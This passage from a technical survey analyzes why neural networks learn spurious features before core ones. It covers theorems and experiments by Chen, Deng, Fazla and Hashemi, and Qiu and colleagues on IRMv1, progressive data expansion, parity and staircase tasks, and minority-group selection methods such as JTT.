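The vectors $v_c$ and $v_s$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other and to the noise. As in the two-sign example, the core sign $x_c$ is wrong 25% of the time, and the spurious sign $x_s$ is wrong 10% or 20% of the time, depending on the training domain.

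The network has $2m$ filters, and each filter reads both patches. Half of them add to the output and half subtract from it:

$$f(x)=\frac1m\sum_{j=\pm1}j\sum_{r=1}^{m}\big[\psi(w_{j,r}^\top x_1)+\psi(w_{j,r}^\top x_2)\big].$$

The output weights $\pm1/m$ never change, so training affects only the filters. Each gradient step adds some combination of training patches to a filter, which means that we can always split the filter into its starting value, a core part, a spurious part and a noise part:

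$$w_{j,r}(t)=w_{j,r}(0)+j\,\gamma_c(t)\,v_c+j\,\gamma_s(t)\,v_s+\text{noise part}.$$

The coefficients $\gamma_c$ and $\gamma_s$ measure how much of each feature the filter has learned.

The main theorem uses the linear activation $\psi(z)=z$. Every filter then has the same two coefficients, and if the starting weights and the noise are small, the output is close to $w_cx_c+w_sx_s$ with $w_c=2\gamma_c$ and $w_s=2\gamma_s$. The proof follows the sum $S=w_c+w_s$ and the difference $D=w_s-w_c$, because each evolves without the other. With unlimited data and very small steps, the recursion becomes

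$$\frac{dS}{dt}=\frac{2\,(0.6375-0.0375\,e^{S})}{1+e^{S}},\qquad \frac{dD}{dt}=\frac{2\,(0.2125-0.1125\,e^{D})}{1+e^{D}}.$$

The four constants are the shares of the four kinds of example in the two-sign table. Time $t$ is the product of the learning rate, the number of steps, and a constant that depends on the width.

Both numerators start positive and fall to zero as $S$ and $D$ grow, so $S$ rises steadily to $\ln 17=2.83$ and $D$ to $\ln 1.89=0.64$. Since $D$ keeps rising, the spurious weight always grows faster than the core weight.

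| $t$ | Core weight | Spurious weight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.21 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| 10 | 0.80 | 1.30 |
| 30 | 1.03 | 1.66 |
| Limit | 1.10 | 1.73 |

The limits are the log-odds weights from the two-sign example.

Chen and colleagues prove the ordering for finite samples, provided that both features are right more often than wrong and that, on average, the core feature disagrees with the label clearly more often than the spurious one does. Their theorem requires a learning rate inversely proportional to the number of steps. In the example, this limits the theorem to $t$ below about 4.7, roughly the second row of the table, but the equations above show that the ordering also holds for larger $t$. The argument treats both features the same way, so a core feature that is more reliable than the spurious one grows faster.

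The network learns both features here in the sense that both coefficients grow. But its predictions follow the spurious sign from the start because $D$ is positive, so the core correlation stays at zero throughout training.

The linear model doesn't explain why refitting the last layer works so well, although Chen and colleagues take the theorem as an explanation. Every filter learns the same mixture, $0.55\,v_c+0.87\,v_s$ or its negative, as in the two-neuron network that a new last layer could not repair. The filters differ only in their random starting weights. These had a standard deviation of 0.01 in the researchers' simulations, so the differences are too small for a new last layer to use easily.

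An appendix outlines how to extend the result to nonlinear activations. The outline relies on an earlier theorem by Hu and colleagues, which shows that a wide two-layer network trained with squared error stays close to a linear model early in training. Chen and colleagues explain how to rewrite their network in the form the theorem requires, but leave the new derivation for squared error to be done along the same lines. The completed argument would show only that a nonlinear network resembles the linear one early in training.

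### Why the IRMv1 penalty needs features to work on

Chen and colleagues then ask whether training for invariance can make up for what ERM has learned poorly. IRMv1 adds the penalty $\lambda C_e^2$ to the loss $L_e$ of each domain $e$, where

$$C_e=\frac{d}{dw}L_e(w\cdot f)\Big|_{w=1}$$

measures how the domain's loss would change if we scaled all outputs up slightly. $C_e$ is zero if the outputs already have the best scale for that domain. It is also zero if every output is zero, because scaling then has no effect.

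This second case traps a network that starts with small weights. If the average margin in a domain is a small number $\bar m$, the domain's loss and penalty together are about

$$\ln 2-\frac{\bar m}{2}+\frac{\lambda\bar m^2}{4},$$

which is lowest at $\bar m=1/\lambda$. In their simulation, the researchers set $\lambda$ to $10^8$, so the outputs stop growing almost immediately. The researchers prove that, with a heavy penalty and small starting weights, $C_e$ goes to zero in every domain while the core and spurious coefficients both stay near zero. This holds for any number of training domains. The predictor $1.10\,x_c$ also has zero penalty and a lower loss, but training would have to pass through heavily penalized predictors to reach it.

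The result is different when training starts from a network that ERM has already trained. At the weights (1.10, 1.73), $C_e$ is −0.058 in the domain with 10% spurious disagreement and +0.058 in the one with 20%, so the outputs are too cautious for the first domain and too confident for the second. A gradient step on the penalty raises the core weight and lowers the spurious weight about 1.9 times as fast. Chen and colleagues prove the direction of this first step for a network whose ERM training has converged, and in their simulations the trend continued.

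They also prove that when a network has learned the spurious feature but has a negligible core coefficient, the next IRMv1 step makes the core coefficient even smaller. They conclude that IRMv1 can amplify features but hardly ever learns new ones.

The result is narrower than this conclusion. In the example, ERM never produces such a network, because the core weight is always at least 60% of the spurious weight. ERM would produce one only if the core feature barely predicted the label. The claim about the next step also depends on how large the spurious weight has grown. If the core weight is zero and the penalty is very heavy, the step lowers the core weight only when the spurious weight is below about 1.56. At the fully trained value of 1.73, the step raises the core weight.

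### Evidence from Colored MNIST

The Colored MNIST experiments used the same disagreement rates as the theory, but the network had to recognize real digits. Chen and colleagues trained it with ERM for varying numbers of epochs before switching to IRMv1 or a similar objective, and the final accuracy depended heavily on the length of the ERM phase. The theory explains why a longer phase can help, since the core coefficient keeps growing. But the coefficients in the theory never shrink, so it does not explain why the researchers had to stop the ERM phase early in their main comparison to prevent overfitting.

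They also proposed Feature Augmented Training (FeAT), a way to learn better features. After an initial round of ERM, FeAT divides the training images into those the network classifies correctly and those it misclassifies. It then trains the network to do well on the second set without losing accuracy on the first, and repeats this as long as it finds new features. On Colored MNIST, most of the images an ERM network misclassifies have a misleading color, so the second set consists mostly of the minority group.

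The table shows test accuracy in percent after the researchers froze the features and trained with IRMv1. The color correlation changes at test time, and the oracle is their reference for the best attainable accuracy.

| Training data | ERM features | FeAT features | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit wrong 25%, color wrong 10% and 20% | 59.8 | 70.6 | 72.0 |
| Digit wrong 10%, color wrong 20% and 25% | 73.8 | 82.3 | 86.6 |

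The first row fits the claim that the quality of the ERM features limits what IRMv1 can achieve. The second row is harder to reconcile with the theory. The linear model would rely on the digit, the more reliable feature, and score 90%, but ERM without invariance training scored only 73.8%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model in which both features are single directions doesn't account for a digit's shape being harder to learn than its color.

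FeAT's test accuracy also depended on the number of rounds. On the first dataset, it was 11.1% after one round, 70.6% after two and 10.1% after three. The third round destroyed features that the network had already learned.

On real data, the difference in features was smaller. The researchers took five datasets from WILDS, a collection of real-world distribution shifts, and refitted the last layer on data without the spurious correlation. FeAT features beat ERM features by at most 1.6 percentage points. On CivilComments, a set of online comments labeled as toxic or not, the refitted layer reached 77.3% worst-group accuracy with either set of features. Without refitting, and with an ordinary ERM objective, worst-group accuracy was 68.1% for FeAT and 55.5% for ERM. This suggests that on CivilComments, FeAT mostly improved how the network weighted its features.

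### A network that barely learns the core feature

*Robust Learning with Progressive Data Expansion Against Spurious Correlation*, by Yihe Deng, Yu Yang and colleagues, uses a model that looks similar. Each input has three patches in random order: a core patch $\beta_c\,y\,v_c$, a spurious patch $\beta_s\,a\,v_s$, and a noise patch. The sign $a$ equals the label $y$ with probability $p>0.5$, while the core patch always has the sign of $y$. The feature strengths are $\beta_c$ and $\beta_s$, and the core feature is much weaker.

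The network sums the cubes of its filters' responses over all patches:

$$f(x)=\sum_{j}\sum_{q=1}^{3}\big(w_j^\top x^{(q)}\big)^3.$$

Let $c_j=w_j^\top v_c$ and $s_j=w_j^\top v_s$ be the core and spurious components of filter $j$. At the start of training, all examples have about the same loss, and a gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ changes the components by

$$\Delta c_j=\tfrac32\,\eta\,\beta_c^3\,c_j^2,\qquad \Delta s_j=\tfrac32\,\eta\,\beta_s^3\,(2p-1)\,s_j^2.$$

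The factor $2p-1$ has the same cause as in Nagarajan and colleagues' statistical skew.

In the linear model, a component's growth does not depend on its size. Here it is proportional to the square of the size, because the derivative of $z^3$ is $3z^2$. A component that starts at a positive value $z_0$ and grows at the rate $Az^2$ follows

$$z(t)=\frac{z_0}{1-Az_0t}.$$

It hardly changes for a long time and then shoots up when $t$ approaches $1/(Az_0)$. Suppose that both components start at the same value. When the spurious one takes off, the core one has grown only by the factor $1/(1-r)$, where

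$$r=\frac{\beta_c^3}{\beta_s^3\,(2p-1)}.$$

Even if the core feature grows half as fast as the spurious one ($r=0.5$), its component has only doubled by then. In Deng and colleagues' synthetic data, the strengths were 0.2 and 1 and $p$ was 98%, so $r=0.008$ and the core component grows by less than 1%.

The researchers prove that after a number of steps proportional to $1/(\eta\beta_s^3\sigma_0)$, where $\sigma_0$ is the scale of the starting weights, at least one filter has learned the spurious feature and no filter has a core component much larger than at the start. The network then predicts $a$, so its accuracy is $p$ on average and 0% on the minority group.

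They describe the condition for this as

$$\beta_c^3<\beta_s^3\,(2p-1).$$

At an agreement rate of 55%, the core feature must be less than 46% as strong as the spurious one. The threshold rises to 79% at an agreement rate of 75%, and to 97% at 95%, the agreement rate of Waterbirds. If the core feature is stronger ($\beta_c>\beta_s$), the network learns it first despite the imbalance. In the experiment with the two strengths swapped, the network learned the core feature even though $p$ was still 98%.

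Beyond this condition, the proof assumes that $\beta_c^3$ goes to zero as the input dimension grows while $\beta_s^3(2p-1)$ stays constant, so it covers only core features that are far weaker than the spurious ones. When the two rates are close, the outcome also depends on which filters happen to start with larger components. The proof also assumes, as earlier work does, that the filters' responses to the noise patches stay small throughout training.

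#### Starting with balanced data

The factor $2p-1$ is zero when the groups are balanced, so the spurious component doesn't grow at first. This motivates progressive data expansion (PDE), which requires group labels. PDE first trains the network on a small balanced subset, for example 224 of the 4,795 images in Waterbirds, and then adds the remaining data a few examples at a time. The table shows worst-group accuracy in percent for pretrained networks. Its results for last-layer retraining use the version that fits the new layer on validation data.

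| Dataset | ERM | Group DRO | Last-layer retraining | PDE, balanced stage only | PDE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.0 | 86.7 | 92.9 | 86.0 | 90.3 |
| CelebA | 45.0 | 86.3 | 88.3 | 87.8 | 91.0 |
| CivilComments | 58.2 | 69.4 | 70.1 | 67.7 | 71.5 |

PDE beat group DRO on all three datasets. On Waterbirds, it reached its best validation result in 9 epochs, compared with 92 for group DRO. Most of its gain over ERM came from the balanced stage. Last-layer retraining did better than PDE on Waterbirds and 1.4 to 2.7 points worse on the other two datasets, so correcting only the weights recovered most of what PDE achieved by changing the features.

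Deng and colleagues attribute the gain from the second stage to momentum, a running average of past gradients that continues to push the filters toward the core feature. Their Waterbirds experiments support this, since accuracy fell quickly when they reset the momentum after the balanced stage. Resetting it hardly mattered on the synthetic data, where worst-group accuracy was 93.0% with momentum carried over and 92.5% with a reset, but only 74.2% when they added all the remaining data at once. The synthetic result fits better with the explanation that, once the core component is large, newly added majority examples already have a small loss and so contribute little to the spurious gradient.

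### The same race in a very wide network

A third analysis replaces the small network with an extremely wide one. In the neural tangent kernel regime, a network is so wide that its weights $W$ barely move from their random starting values $W_0$ during training. We can then approximate its output by

$$f(x;W)\approx f(x;W_0)+\nabla_Wf(x;W_0)^\top(W-W_0).$$

This model is linear in $W$, although it can still be nonlinear in $x$. Training amounts to linear regression or classification on the fixed features $\nabla_Wf(x;W_0)$. The network does not develop new features, so "learning" a feature in this regime means that the output comes to depend on it.

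Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, study this regime with spiked-covariance data, in which the input is mostly random noise but varies much more along a few directions, here the core and spurious ones. They prove that if

$$\beta_s\,(2p-1)>\beta_c,$$

then for some period at the start of training, the expected margin is positive for every majority example and negative for every minority example. The majority losses are therefore below $\ln 2$, the loss of a network that always outputs zero, and the minority losses are above it.

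The condition comes from comparing how fast two contributions to the output grow. Early in training, the core contribution to the margin grows at a rate proportional to $\beta_c$ in every example. The spurious contribution grows in magnitude at a rate proportional to $\beta_s(2p-1)$, and it is positive in the majority group and negative in the minority group. The minority margin is the core contribution minus the magnitude of the spurious one, so it is negative when the spurious contribution grows faster.

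The strengths enter to the first power here and to the third power in Deng and colleagues' condition. These powers are not directly comparable, because Fazla and Hashemi deliberately avoid a strict definition of strength in their main text. The theorem does not quantify how long the initial period lasts or imply that the core contribution stays small.

To illustrate the effect, they trained a ResNet-50 on Waterbirds and tracked its average output for landbirds on land. They fed it the whole image, the bird alone and the background alone. The output for the background settled much sooner than the output for the bird. They conclude that an example's loss mainly indicates whether its background is typical, rather than whether its bird is hard to recognize. Selecting training examples by their loss therefore works poorly when a spurious correlation is strong.

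Their remedy uses one network to score the spurious part of each example and another to score the core part. ERM trained on the 10% of Waterbirds images selected using these scores reached 91.9% worst-group accuracy, compared with 81.2% for class-balanced ERM on all the images. A balanced random subset of the same size, which requires group labels, did slightly better at 92.7%.

### Activation power, strength and training time

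The models disagree mainly because of the activation function. Suppose the features are in separate patches and the activation raises a filter's response to the power $k$ while keeping its sign. Early in training, a component $z$ then grows at a rate proportional to $z^{k-1}$. The table shows the size of the core component when the spurious one reaches 1, if both start at 0.01. It ignores changes in the loss, so it is accurate only for early training.

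| Features | $k=1$ | $k=2$ | $k=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal strength, core right 75%, spurious right 85% | 0.72 | 0.27 | 0.03 |
| Core strength 0.2 and always right, spurious strength 1 and right 98% | 0.22 | 0.012 | 0.010 |

The first row uses the reliabilities from Chen and colleagues. The core component reaches 72% of the spurious one with a linear activation, but only 3% with a cubic activation. The cubic activation also cubes this ratio in the output, so the core feature contributes about 0.004% as much as the spurious one. Whether the network learns both features from the same data therefore depends on the activation.

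Strength matters more as the power increases. In the second row, which uses the values from Deng and colleagues' synthetic data, the core feature is one fifth as strong as the spurious one. Its growth rate is therefore lower by a factor of 5 for $k=1$ and 125 for $k=3$, before we account for the minority group. Reliability appears in the rate as a single factor, whatever the power.

The starting values matter too, but only when a component's growth depends on its size. In the cubic model, the core feature starts growing rapidly first if its component is initially more than $1/r$ times as large as the spurious one, which is 120 times for the values in the second row. Pretraining on images of birds could give a network this kind of head start on Waterbirds, so we can infer little about the pretrained networks in these experiments from a theorem about random starting weights.

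The theorem of Deng and colleagues describes the network when it has just learned the spurious feature, before training ends. The spurious output stops growing near the log-odds $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, which is 3.9 for $p=98\%$. The minority examples are still misclassified then, so their gradients continue to push the core component up. But the average push per example has dropped from 0.5 to $2p(1-p)$, or about 0.04. If both features started at equal values, the core feature would start growing rapidly after about 1,500 times as many steps as the spurious one needed.

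This estimate ignores the noise patches, which the network could use to memorize the minority examples first. In the researchers' experiment, a network trained to convergence with ERM still got every minority example wrong. In the linear model, the corresponding wait is short, but a longer run helps less. The core weight settles at 63% of the spurious weight because the core feature is less reliable in that model.

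## How do complexity and correlation strength slow the learning of the core feature?

Real core features are often more complex than spurious ones, which the single-direction models do not capture. The color of a few pixels may identify a background, while recognizing a bird requires combining many pixels. Qiu and colleagues built a dataset that lets them set the complexity of both features and the agreement rate separately. The core feature always predicts the label correctly, but the time training takes to learn it varies.

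### Parity and XOR

The inputs are strings of $n$ bits, each +1 or −1. (Here $n$ counts input bits, not training examples.) The parity of $k$ bits is their product,

$$\chi(x)=x_1x_2\cdots x_k,$$

which is +1 when an even number of them are −1. XOR is the two-bit case: the product $x_1x_2$ depends only on whether the two bits are equal. No linear function of the bits can compute it, but two ReLU neurons and a constant can, since $x_1x_2=\sigma(x_1+x_2)+\sigma(-x_1-x_2)-1$.

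A learner has to find out which $k$ of the $n$ bits matter. Flipping any one of them flips the parity, so when $k = 10$, a learner that knows only nine of the relevant bits predicts no better than chance. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, point out that on uniformly random inputs the parities of two different sets of bits are uncorrelated. Any wrong set therefore predicts the label correctly half the time, however many of the correct bits it contains, so its accuracy gives no hint about how to improve it. With 20 bits, there are 4,845 possible sets of four and 184,756 possible sets of ten.

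Roughly $k\ln n$ examples contain enough information to identify the $k$ relevant bits of a parity over $n$ inputs, but finding those bits is computationally hard. An algorithm that learns only from noisy averages over the data, as gradient descent essentially does, needs on the order of $n^k$ such averages. In Barak and colleagues' experiments, many kinds of network learned parities of two to four bits among 10 to 30 inputs, and the number of steps grew roughly as a power of $n$, with an exponent proportional to $k$. The loss typically stayed flat for most of training and then dropped abruptly, although the weights had been moving toward the relevant bits all along.

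### Staircase functions

A staircase function adds up parities that grow by one bit at a time:

$$x_1+x_1x_2+x_1x_2x_3+\dots+x_1x_2\cdots x_d.$$

The last term of the staircase function $x_1 + x_1x_2 + \cdots + x_1x_2\cdots x_d$ is a $d$-bit parity, but gradient descent can reach that term in small steps. The first bit correlates with the output by itself, so the network finds it quickly. Once some neurons respond to $x_1$, the term $x_1x_2$ makes $x_2$ easy to find, and each later term makes the next bit easy to find in the same way. Experiments in *The staircase property* (2021) showed networks learning the simpler terms before the complex ones.

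Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, measure this kind of difficulty by the leap. The leap is the largest number of new bits that any one term of a function adds when the terms are ordered to make that number as small as possible. A staircase has leap 1, and a single $k$-bit parity has leap $k$. The paper conjectures that gradient descent on fresh examples needs about $n^{k-1}$ steps for a leap of $k\ge 2$ and about $n$ steps for a leap of 1, ignoring logarithmic factors. A four-step staircase would then take about $n$ steps, and a four-bit parity about $n^3$.

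They prove a version of this for a class of functions on Gaussian inputs, with a modified training procedure. Their earlier *The merged-staircase property* (2022) showed that leap-1 structure is necessary, and nearly sufficient, for a very wide two-layer network to learn from a number of examples proportional to $n$.

Qiu and colleagues need a label of +1 or −1, so they use the sign of the staircase and count a sum of zero as +1. They regard staircases as closer to real tasks than parities are, because the learning curves of staircases look more like those of real tasks and learning the simple parts of the function helps with learning the complex ones.

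### Setting complexity and agreement separately

Each input in the dataset has $c$ core bits, $s$ spurious bits and some irrelevant bits. The label $y$ is a function $f_c$ of the core bits, and the spurious feature is a function $f_s$ of the spurious bits. With probability $p$, Qiu and colleagues draw an input at random from those where $f_c$ and $f_s$ agree, and otherwise from those where they disagree. Changing $c$ or $s$ changes the complexity of the corresponding feature without changing $p$.

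If both functions are +1 on half of all inputs, the core bits and the spurious bits, taken separately, are still uniformly random. An individual spurious bit then carries no more information about the label than it would on balanced data, except through its role in $f_s$.

The main experiments used a two-layer ReLU network with 100 hidden neurons, trained by stochastic gradient descent on the logistic loss. Each step used 64 new examples, so the network could not memorize a training set. A typical parity experiment paired a 4-bit spurious feature with a 10-bit core feature at $p=0.9$, and a typical staircase experiment paired a 7-step spurious feature with a 14-step core feature.

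### How long the core feature takes

The researchers measured how many epochs (10,000 fresh examples each) the network needed to reach a core correlation of 0.95, and compared this with the number it needed at $p=0.5$, where the spurious bits are useless. For both parities and staircases, simpler spurious features delayed the core feature more, but even a spurious feature almost as complex as the core one caused a delay. Repeated parity runs varied widely when the agreement rate and the spurious complexity were both high, while the staircase runs were stable.

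Agreement rates up to about 80% had little effect on how long the network took to learn the core feature, but beyond that the time rose steeply. Even at $p=0.99$, the network eventually fitted the core function perfectly, provided the penalty on large weights was small. With a penalty above some threshold, it never learned the core feature.

With limited data, the delay became a lasting failure. Many parity runs with 20,000 training examples ended with a low core correlation, and which ones did so depended largely on the random starting weights. High agreement rates considerably worsened the final result for parities trained on 40,000 examples, and also worsened it for staircases trained on 60,000. Some of this may come from the parity task itself rather than the spurious correlation. *Repetita Iuvant* (2024) found that passing over the same data repeatedly speeds up the learning of some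 staircase functions, but that 3-bit parities stay hard. Barak and colleagues trained networks that learned parities from small samples, long after fitting the training set, but they used weight decay, which Qiu and colleagues left out by default for these tasks.

Complexity had a similar effect on Dominoes images. The core task was to tell trucks from cars at $p=0.95$. The spurious task was, from easiest to hardest, to tell apart the digits 0 and 1, the digits 7 and 9, or dresses and coats. Harder spurious tasks hurt the final result less. Networks pretrained on ImageNet were much less sensitive to both the spurious task and the agreement rate.

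### Why the simpler feature gets a head start

The Boolean setting allows an exact calculation of the first gradient step. Compared with uniformly random inputs, the training data contain each input on which the features agree $2p$ times as often, and each one on which they disagree $2(1-p)$ times as often. Both cases fit the single expression $1+(2p-1)f_sf_c$. Multiplying by the label $y=f_c$, and using $f_c^2=1$, gives for any function $g$ of the input

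$$\mathbb{E}_{train}[\,y\,g(x)\,]=\mathbb{E}_{uniform}\big[\big(f_c+(2p-1)f_s\big)\,g(x)\big].$$

At the start of training, the network behaves as if the two features were uncorrelated and its target were the core feature plus $2p-1$ times the spurious feature. The factor $2p-1$ also appeared in the statistical skew and in the cubic network.

Now take a neuron whose weights are all 1, in a network whose output is still zero. Its ReLU is active when more than half of the bits are +1, so the push on the weight of bit $j$ is proportional to the average of $y\,x_j\,\mathrm{Maj}(x)$, where $\mathrm{Maj}$ is the majority vote of all $n$ bits. If $j$ is a core bit, $f_cx_j$ is the parity of the other $c-1$ core bits. If it is an irrelevant bit, $f_cx_j$ is a parity of $c+1$ bits. Write $M_k$ for the correlation between the majority vote and a parity of $k$ bits. The push on a core bit then exceeds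 the push on an irrelevant bit by an amount proportional to

$$M_{c-1}-M_{c+1},$$

and the push on a spurious bit exceeds it by an amount proportional to

$$(2p-1)\,(M_{s-1}-M_{s+1}).$$

These differences are what let the network tell useful bits from useless ones. For a fixed $k$, the size of $M_k$ falls as $n^{-k/2}$ when the number of inputs grows, so the spurious difference is larger than the core one by a factor that grows as

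$$(2p-1)\,n^{(c-s)/2}.$$

This expression gives a growth rate and omits a constant factor, which can be small. With a 10-bit core parity, a 4-bit spurious parity and $p=0.9$, the expression is about 7,400 for 21 inputs, while the exact ratio, computed from the coefficients of the majority function, is 16. For 101 inputs, the exact ratio is about 6,100. The table shows the exact ratios for 21 inputs and a 10-bit core parity, along with the agreement rate at which the two differences are equal.

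| Spurious bits | Spurious advantage at $p=0.9$ | Agreement rate for no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 278 | 50.1% |
| 4 | 16 | 52.4% |
| 6 | 3.3 | 62.2% |
| 8 | 1.3 | 81.8% |

Qiu and colleagues suggest this crossing point as one reason for the threshold in their experiments, since the spurious gradient can exceed the core gradient only when the correlation is strong enough. That could explain a threshold near 80% if the spurious feature is almost as complex as the core one. For a 4-bit spurious feature, the crossing happens at far too weak a correlation, so something else must make the learning time rise so steeply in that case.

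### What remains of the core gradient

After the network has learned the spurious feature and nothing else, its best output gives $f_s$ the log-odds weight from the two-sign example,

$$h_s(x)=\ln\frac{p}{1-p}\;f_s(x).$$

At this output, the network assigns probability $p$ to the label that the spurious feature indicates. The size of the logistic loss's derivative is the probability assigned to the wrong label, which is $1-p$ for a majority example and $p$ for a minority example.

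Consider another neuron, with weights $w$ and last-layer weight $b$, that still contributes almost nothing to the output. The gradient pushes its weights in the direction

$$b\,\Big(p(1-p)\,\mathbb{E}_{maj}\big[y\,\sigma'(w^\top x)\,x\big]+(1-p)\,p\;\mathbb{E}_{min}\big[y\,\sigma'(w^\top x)\,x\big]\Big),$$

where $\sigma'$ is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 if not. In each term, the first factor is the group's share of the data and the second is the size of its loss derivative. The two products are equal, so the groups now contribute equally even though one may be a hundred times larger. Averaging over both groups with equal weight is the same as averaging over balanced data, so the push is

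$$2p(1-p)\;b\;\mathbb{E}_{uniform}\big[f_c(x)\,\sigma'(w^\top x)\,x\big].$$

Without a spurious correlation, every example would have a loss derivative of $1/2$, and the factor in front would also be $1/2$. Dividing the factor with the correlation by $1/2$ gives the slowdown, $4p(1-p)$.

| Agreement rate $p$ | Spurious margin $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ | Core gradient factor $4p(1-p)$ | Times slower |
|---|---|---|---|
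| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 0.7 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 1.2 |
| 0.8 | 1.39 | 0.64 | 1.6 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 0.36 | 2.8 |
| 0.95 | 2.94 | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 0.04 | 25 |
| 0.999 | 6.91 | 0.004 | 250 |

The last column barely changes up to 0.7 or 0.8 and then rises quickly, much like the measured training times. A smooth formula can therefore produce an apparent threshold without a sudden change in how the network learns. The factor is never zero below $p=1$, which fits the network's eventual success at $p=0.99$.

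At this moment the remaining neurons receive a smaller version of the gradient they would get from balanced data. The spurious feature therefore does not push them in a wrong direction, and training on the biased data amounts to training on balanced data with a lower learning rate.

#### Why a simpler spurious feature costs more

The agreement rate determines how much the core gradient shrinks, and the spurious feature's complexity determines when. Suppose that the core feature alone would take 100 units of time, and that the factor $4p(1-p)$ slows its progress from the moment the network has learned the spurious feature. If that happens at time $T_s$, the total time is

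$$T_s+\frac{100-T_s}{4p(1-p)}.$$

| Time to learn the spurious feature | $p=0.8$ | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.99$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 151 | 260 | 2,283 |
| 50 | 128 | 189 | 1,313 |
| 90 | 106 | 118 | 343 |

This sketch simplifies the real dynamics, in which the slowdown sets in gradually and $T_s$ depends on $p$. But it reproduces the measured pattern. Simple spurious features delay learning of the core feature most, and a spurious feature almost as hard to learn as the core feature still causes a clear delay when $p$ is high.

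#### Why limited data hurts

The same calculation suggests why the delay becomes a failure when data are scarce. A network trained on a finite sample has to pick out the core gradient from sampling noise. The mean square of the loss derivatives is

$$p(1-p)^2+(1-p)p^2=p(1-p),$$

compared with $1/4$ on balanced data, so the noise shrinks only by the square root of $4p(1-p)$, while the signal shrinks by the whole factor. To detect the core gradient equally well, the network then needs about $1/(4p(1-p))$ times as many examples. At $p=0.99$, 40,000 examples are worth about 1,600 balanced ones. That is still twice as good as throwing away majority examples until the groups are equal, which would leave 800.

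The smaller gradient may also explain why a penalty on large weights can prevent the network from learning the core feature at all. The penalty pulls the weights toward zero at a rate that doesn't depend on $p$, so a penalty that is harmless on balanced data can outweigh the core gradient when that gradient is 25 times smaller.

### Which steps are assumed

Qiu and colleagues calculate the gradient at the start of training and at the point where the network has learned only the spurious feature. They do not analyze how the network gets from the first point to the second under ordinary training.

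To get from the start to the second moment, they adapt a layer-wise procedure from Barak and colleagues. It takes one large gradient step on the hidden weights, zeroes the weights with below-average gradients, freezes the hidden layer, and then trains only the last layer. This works because the remaining weights are on the spurious bits, and the last layer can compute the parity of those bits from neurons that respond to their sum with different thresholds. Standard training doesn't explicitly separate the weights this way, and it updates both layers together.

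The stated requirement is $n^{O(s)}/p$ examples when $c$ is much larger than $s$. This cannot hold when $p$ is close to 0.5, because the spurious bits then carry almost no information about the label. The gradient difference in the proof implies a factor of $1/(2p-1)^2$ instead of $1/p$. This correction is minor at the agreement rates that matter here.

The derivation of $4p(1-p)$ assumes that the network consists of two parts, one that computes the ideal spurious output and another whose output is still about zero. In the experiments, most neurons specialized in either the core bits or the spurious bits, but Qiu and colleagues consider it hard to prove that the two parts stay separate. If a neuron responded to both features, its core weights would not evolve independently of its spurious weights.

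The factor also gives the gradient's size only relative to what the same neuron would receive on balanced data. The absolute size depends on how far the remaining neurons have already turned toward the core bits. The factor applies only while the core part is negligible, because every gain in the core margin changes the loss derivatives and therefore the best spurious output.

LaBonte and Muthukumar give a complete training analysis for a simpler case, with XOR as the core feature and one spurious bit. They also study an idealized single neuron in this case, where the core feature's growth rate is again proportional to $p(1-p)$, multiplied by the spurious margin.

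### When the learning phases overlap

With parities of 4 and 10 bits, the network learns the spurious feature first, relies on it completely for a while, and only then starts to use the core feature. The same happens with Dominoes images that have easy digits. It does not happen with staircases, and the reason is visible in the first gradient step.

In a staircase, the products $x_1$, $x_1x_2$, $x_1x_2x_3$ and so on are independent random signs when the bits are. The sign of a staircase with $d$ steps is therefore a majority vote among $d$ independent signs, the first of which is the single bit $x_1$. The correlation between $x_1$ and the result is 0.31 with 7 steps and 0.21 with 14. At $p=0.9$, the factor $2p-1$ reduces the first spurious bit's correlation with the label from 0.31 to 0.25, compared with 0.21 for the first core bit.

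The spurious feature's advantage at the start is thus a factor of 1.2, compared with 16 for the parities. The network learns both staircases at once, from low-degree terms to high-degree ones, and takes longer to finish the longer staircase. The experiments showed this directly, as the network never depended fully on the spurious feature while ignoring the core one.

### Finding the minority group from an early model

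Many methods for removing spurious correlations without group labels depend on there being a point in training when the network has learned the spurious feature but not the core one. Just Train Twice (JTT), from 2021, trains a network briefly, treats the examples it misclassifies as the minority group, and gives them more weight when training a second network. If the first network has learned only the spurious feature, it misclassifies exactly the minority examples.

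Qiu and colleagues scored JTT and similar methods by comparing the set $A$ of examples each method selects with the true minority group $B$. The Jaccard score is $|A\cap B|/|A\cup B|$ and equals 1 only if the two sets are identical. The containment score, $|A\cap B|/|A|$, is the share of selected examples that belong to the minority. They computed both scores for the set selected after each epoch of the first network's training.

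For parities and for datasets with an easy spurious feature, the scores came close to 1 at some point in training. For staircases, neither score exceeded 0.5 at any epoch, so at least half of the examples a method would upweight belonged to the majority group.

The small size of the minority group makes this failure easy to produce. If the first network misclassifies a fraction $e$ of the majority group and a fraction $m$ of the minority group, the Jaccard score of its mistakes is

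$$\frac{(1-p)\,m}{(1-p)+p\,e}.$$

At $p=0.9$, the score is below 0.5 when the network misclassifies more than 11% of the majority group, even if it also misclassifies the whole minority group. At $p=0.95$, the threshold is 5.3%. The table shows the scores the formula gives at $p=0.9$ for a network that has learned only the first few steps of a 7-step spurious staircase and nothing of the core feature.

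| Spurious steps learned | Majority misclassified | Minority misclassified | Jaccard score | Containment score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34% | 66% | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 25% | 75% | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 16% | 84% | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| 7 | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 |

Even after five of the seven steps, most of the mistakes come from majority examples that the network has not yet learned. Selection works less well in a real network, which learns the core staircase alongside the spurious one. By the time it finishes the spurious staircase, it already classifies part of the minority group correctly, so those examples are not selected.

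Other methods rank examples by loss and select the highest. Minority examples tend to rank high, but these methods also require choosing how many to select. In the comparison, the researchers gave these methods the true size of the minority group, which would be unknown in practice. They point out that published results for this family of methods usually also rely on a validation set with group labels for tuning.

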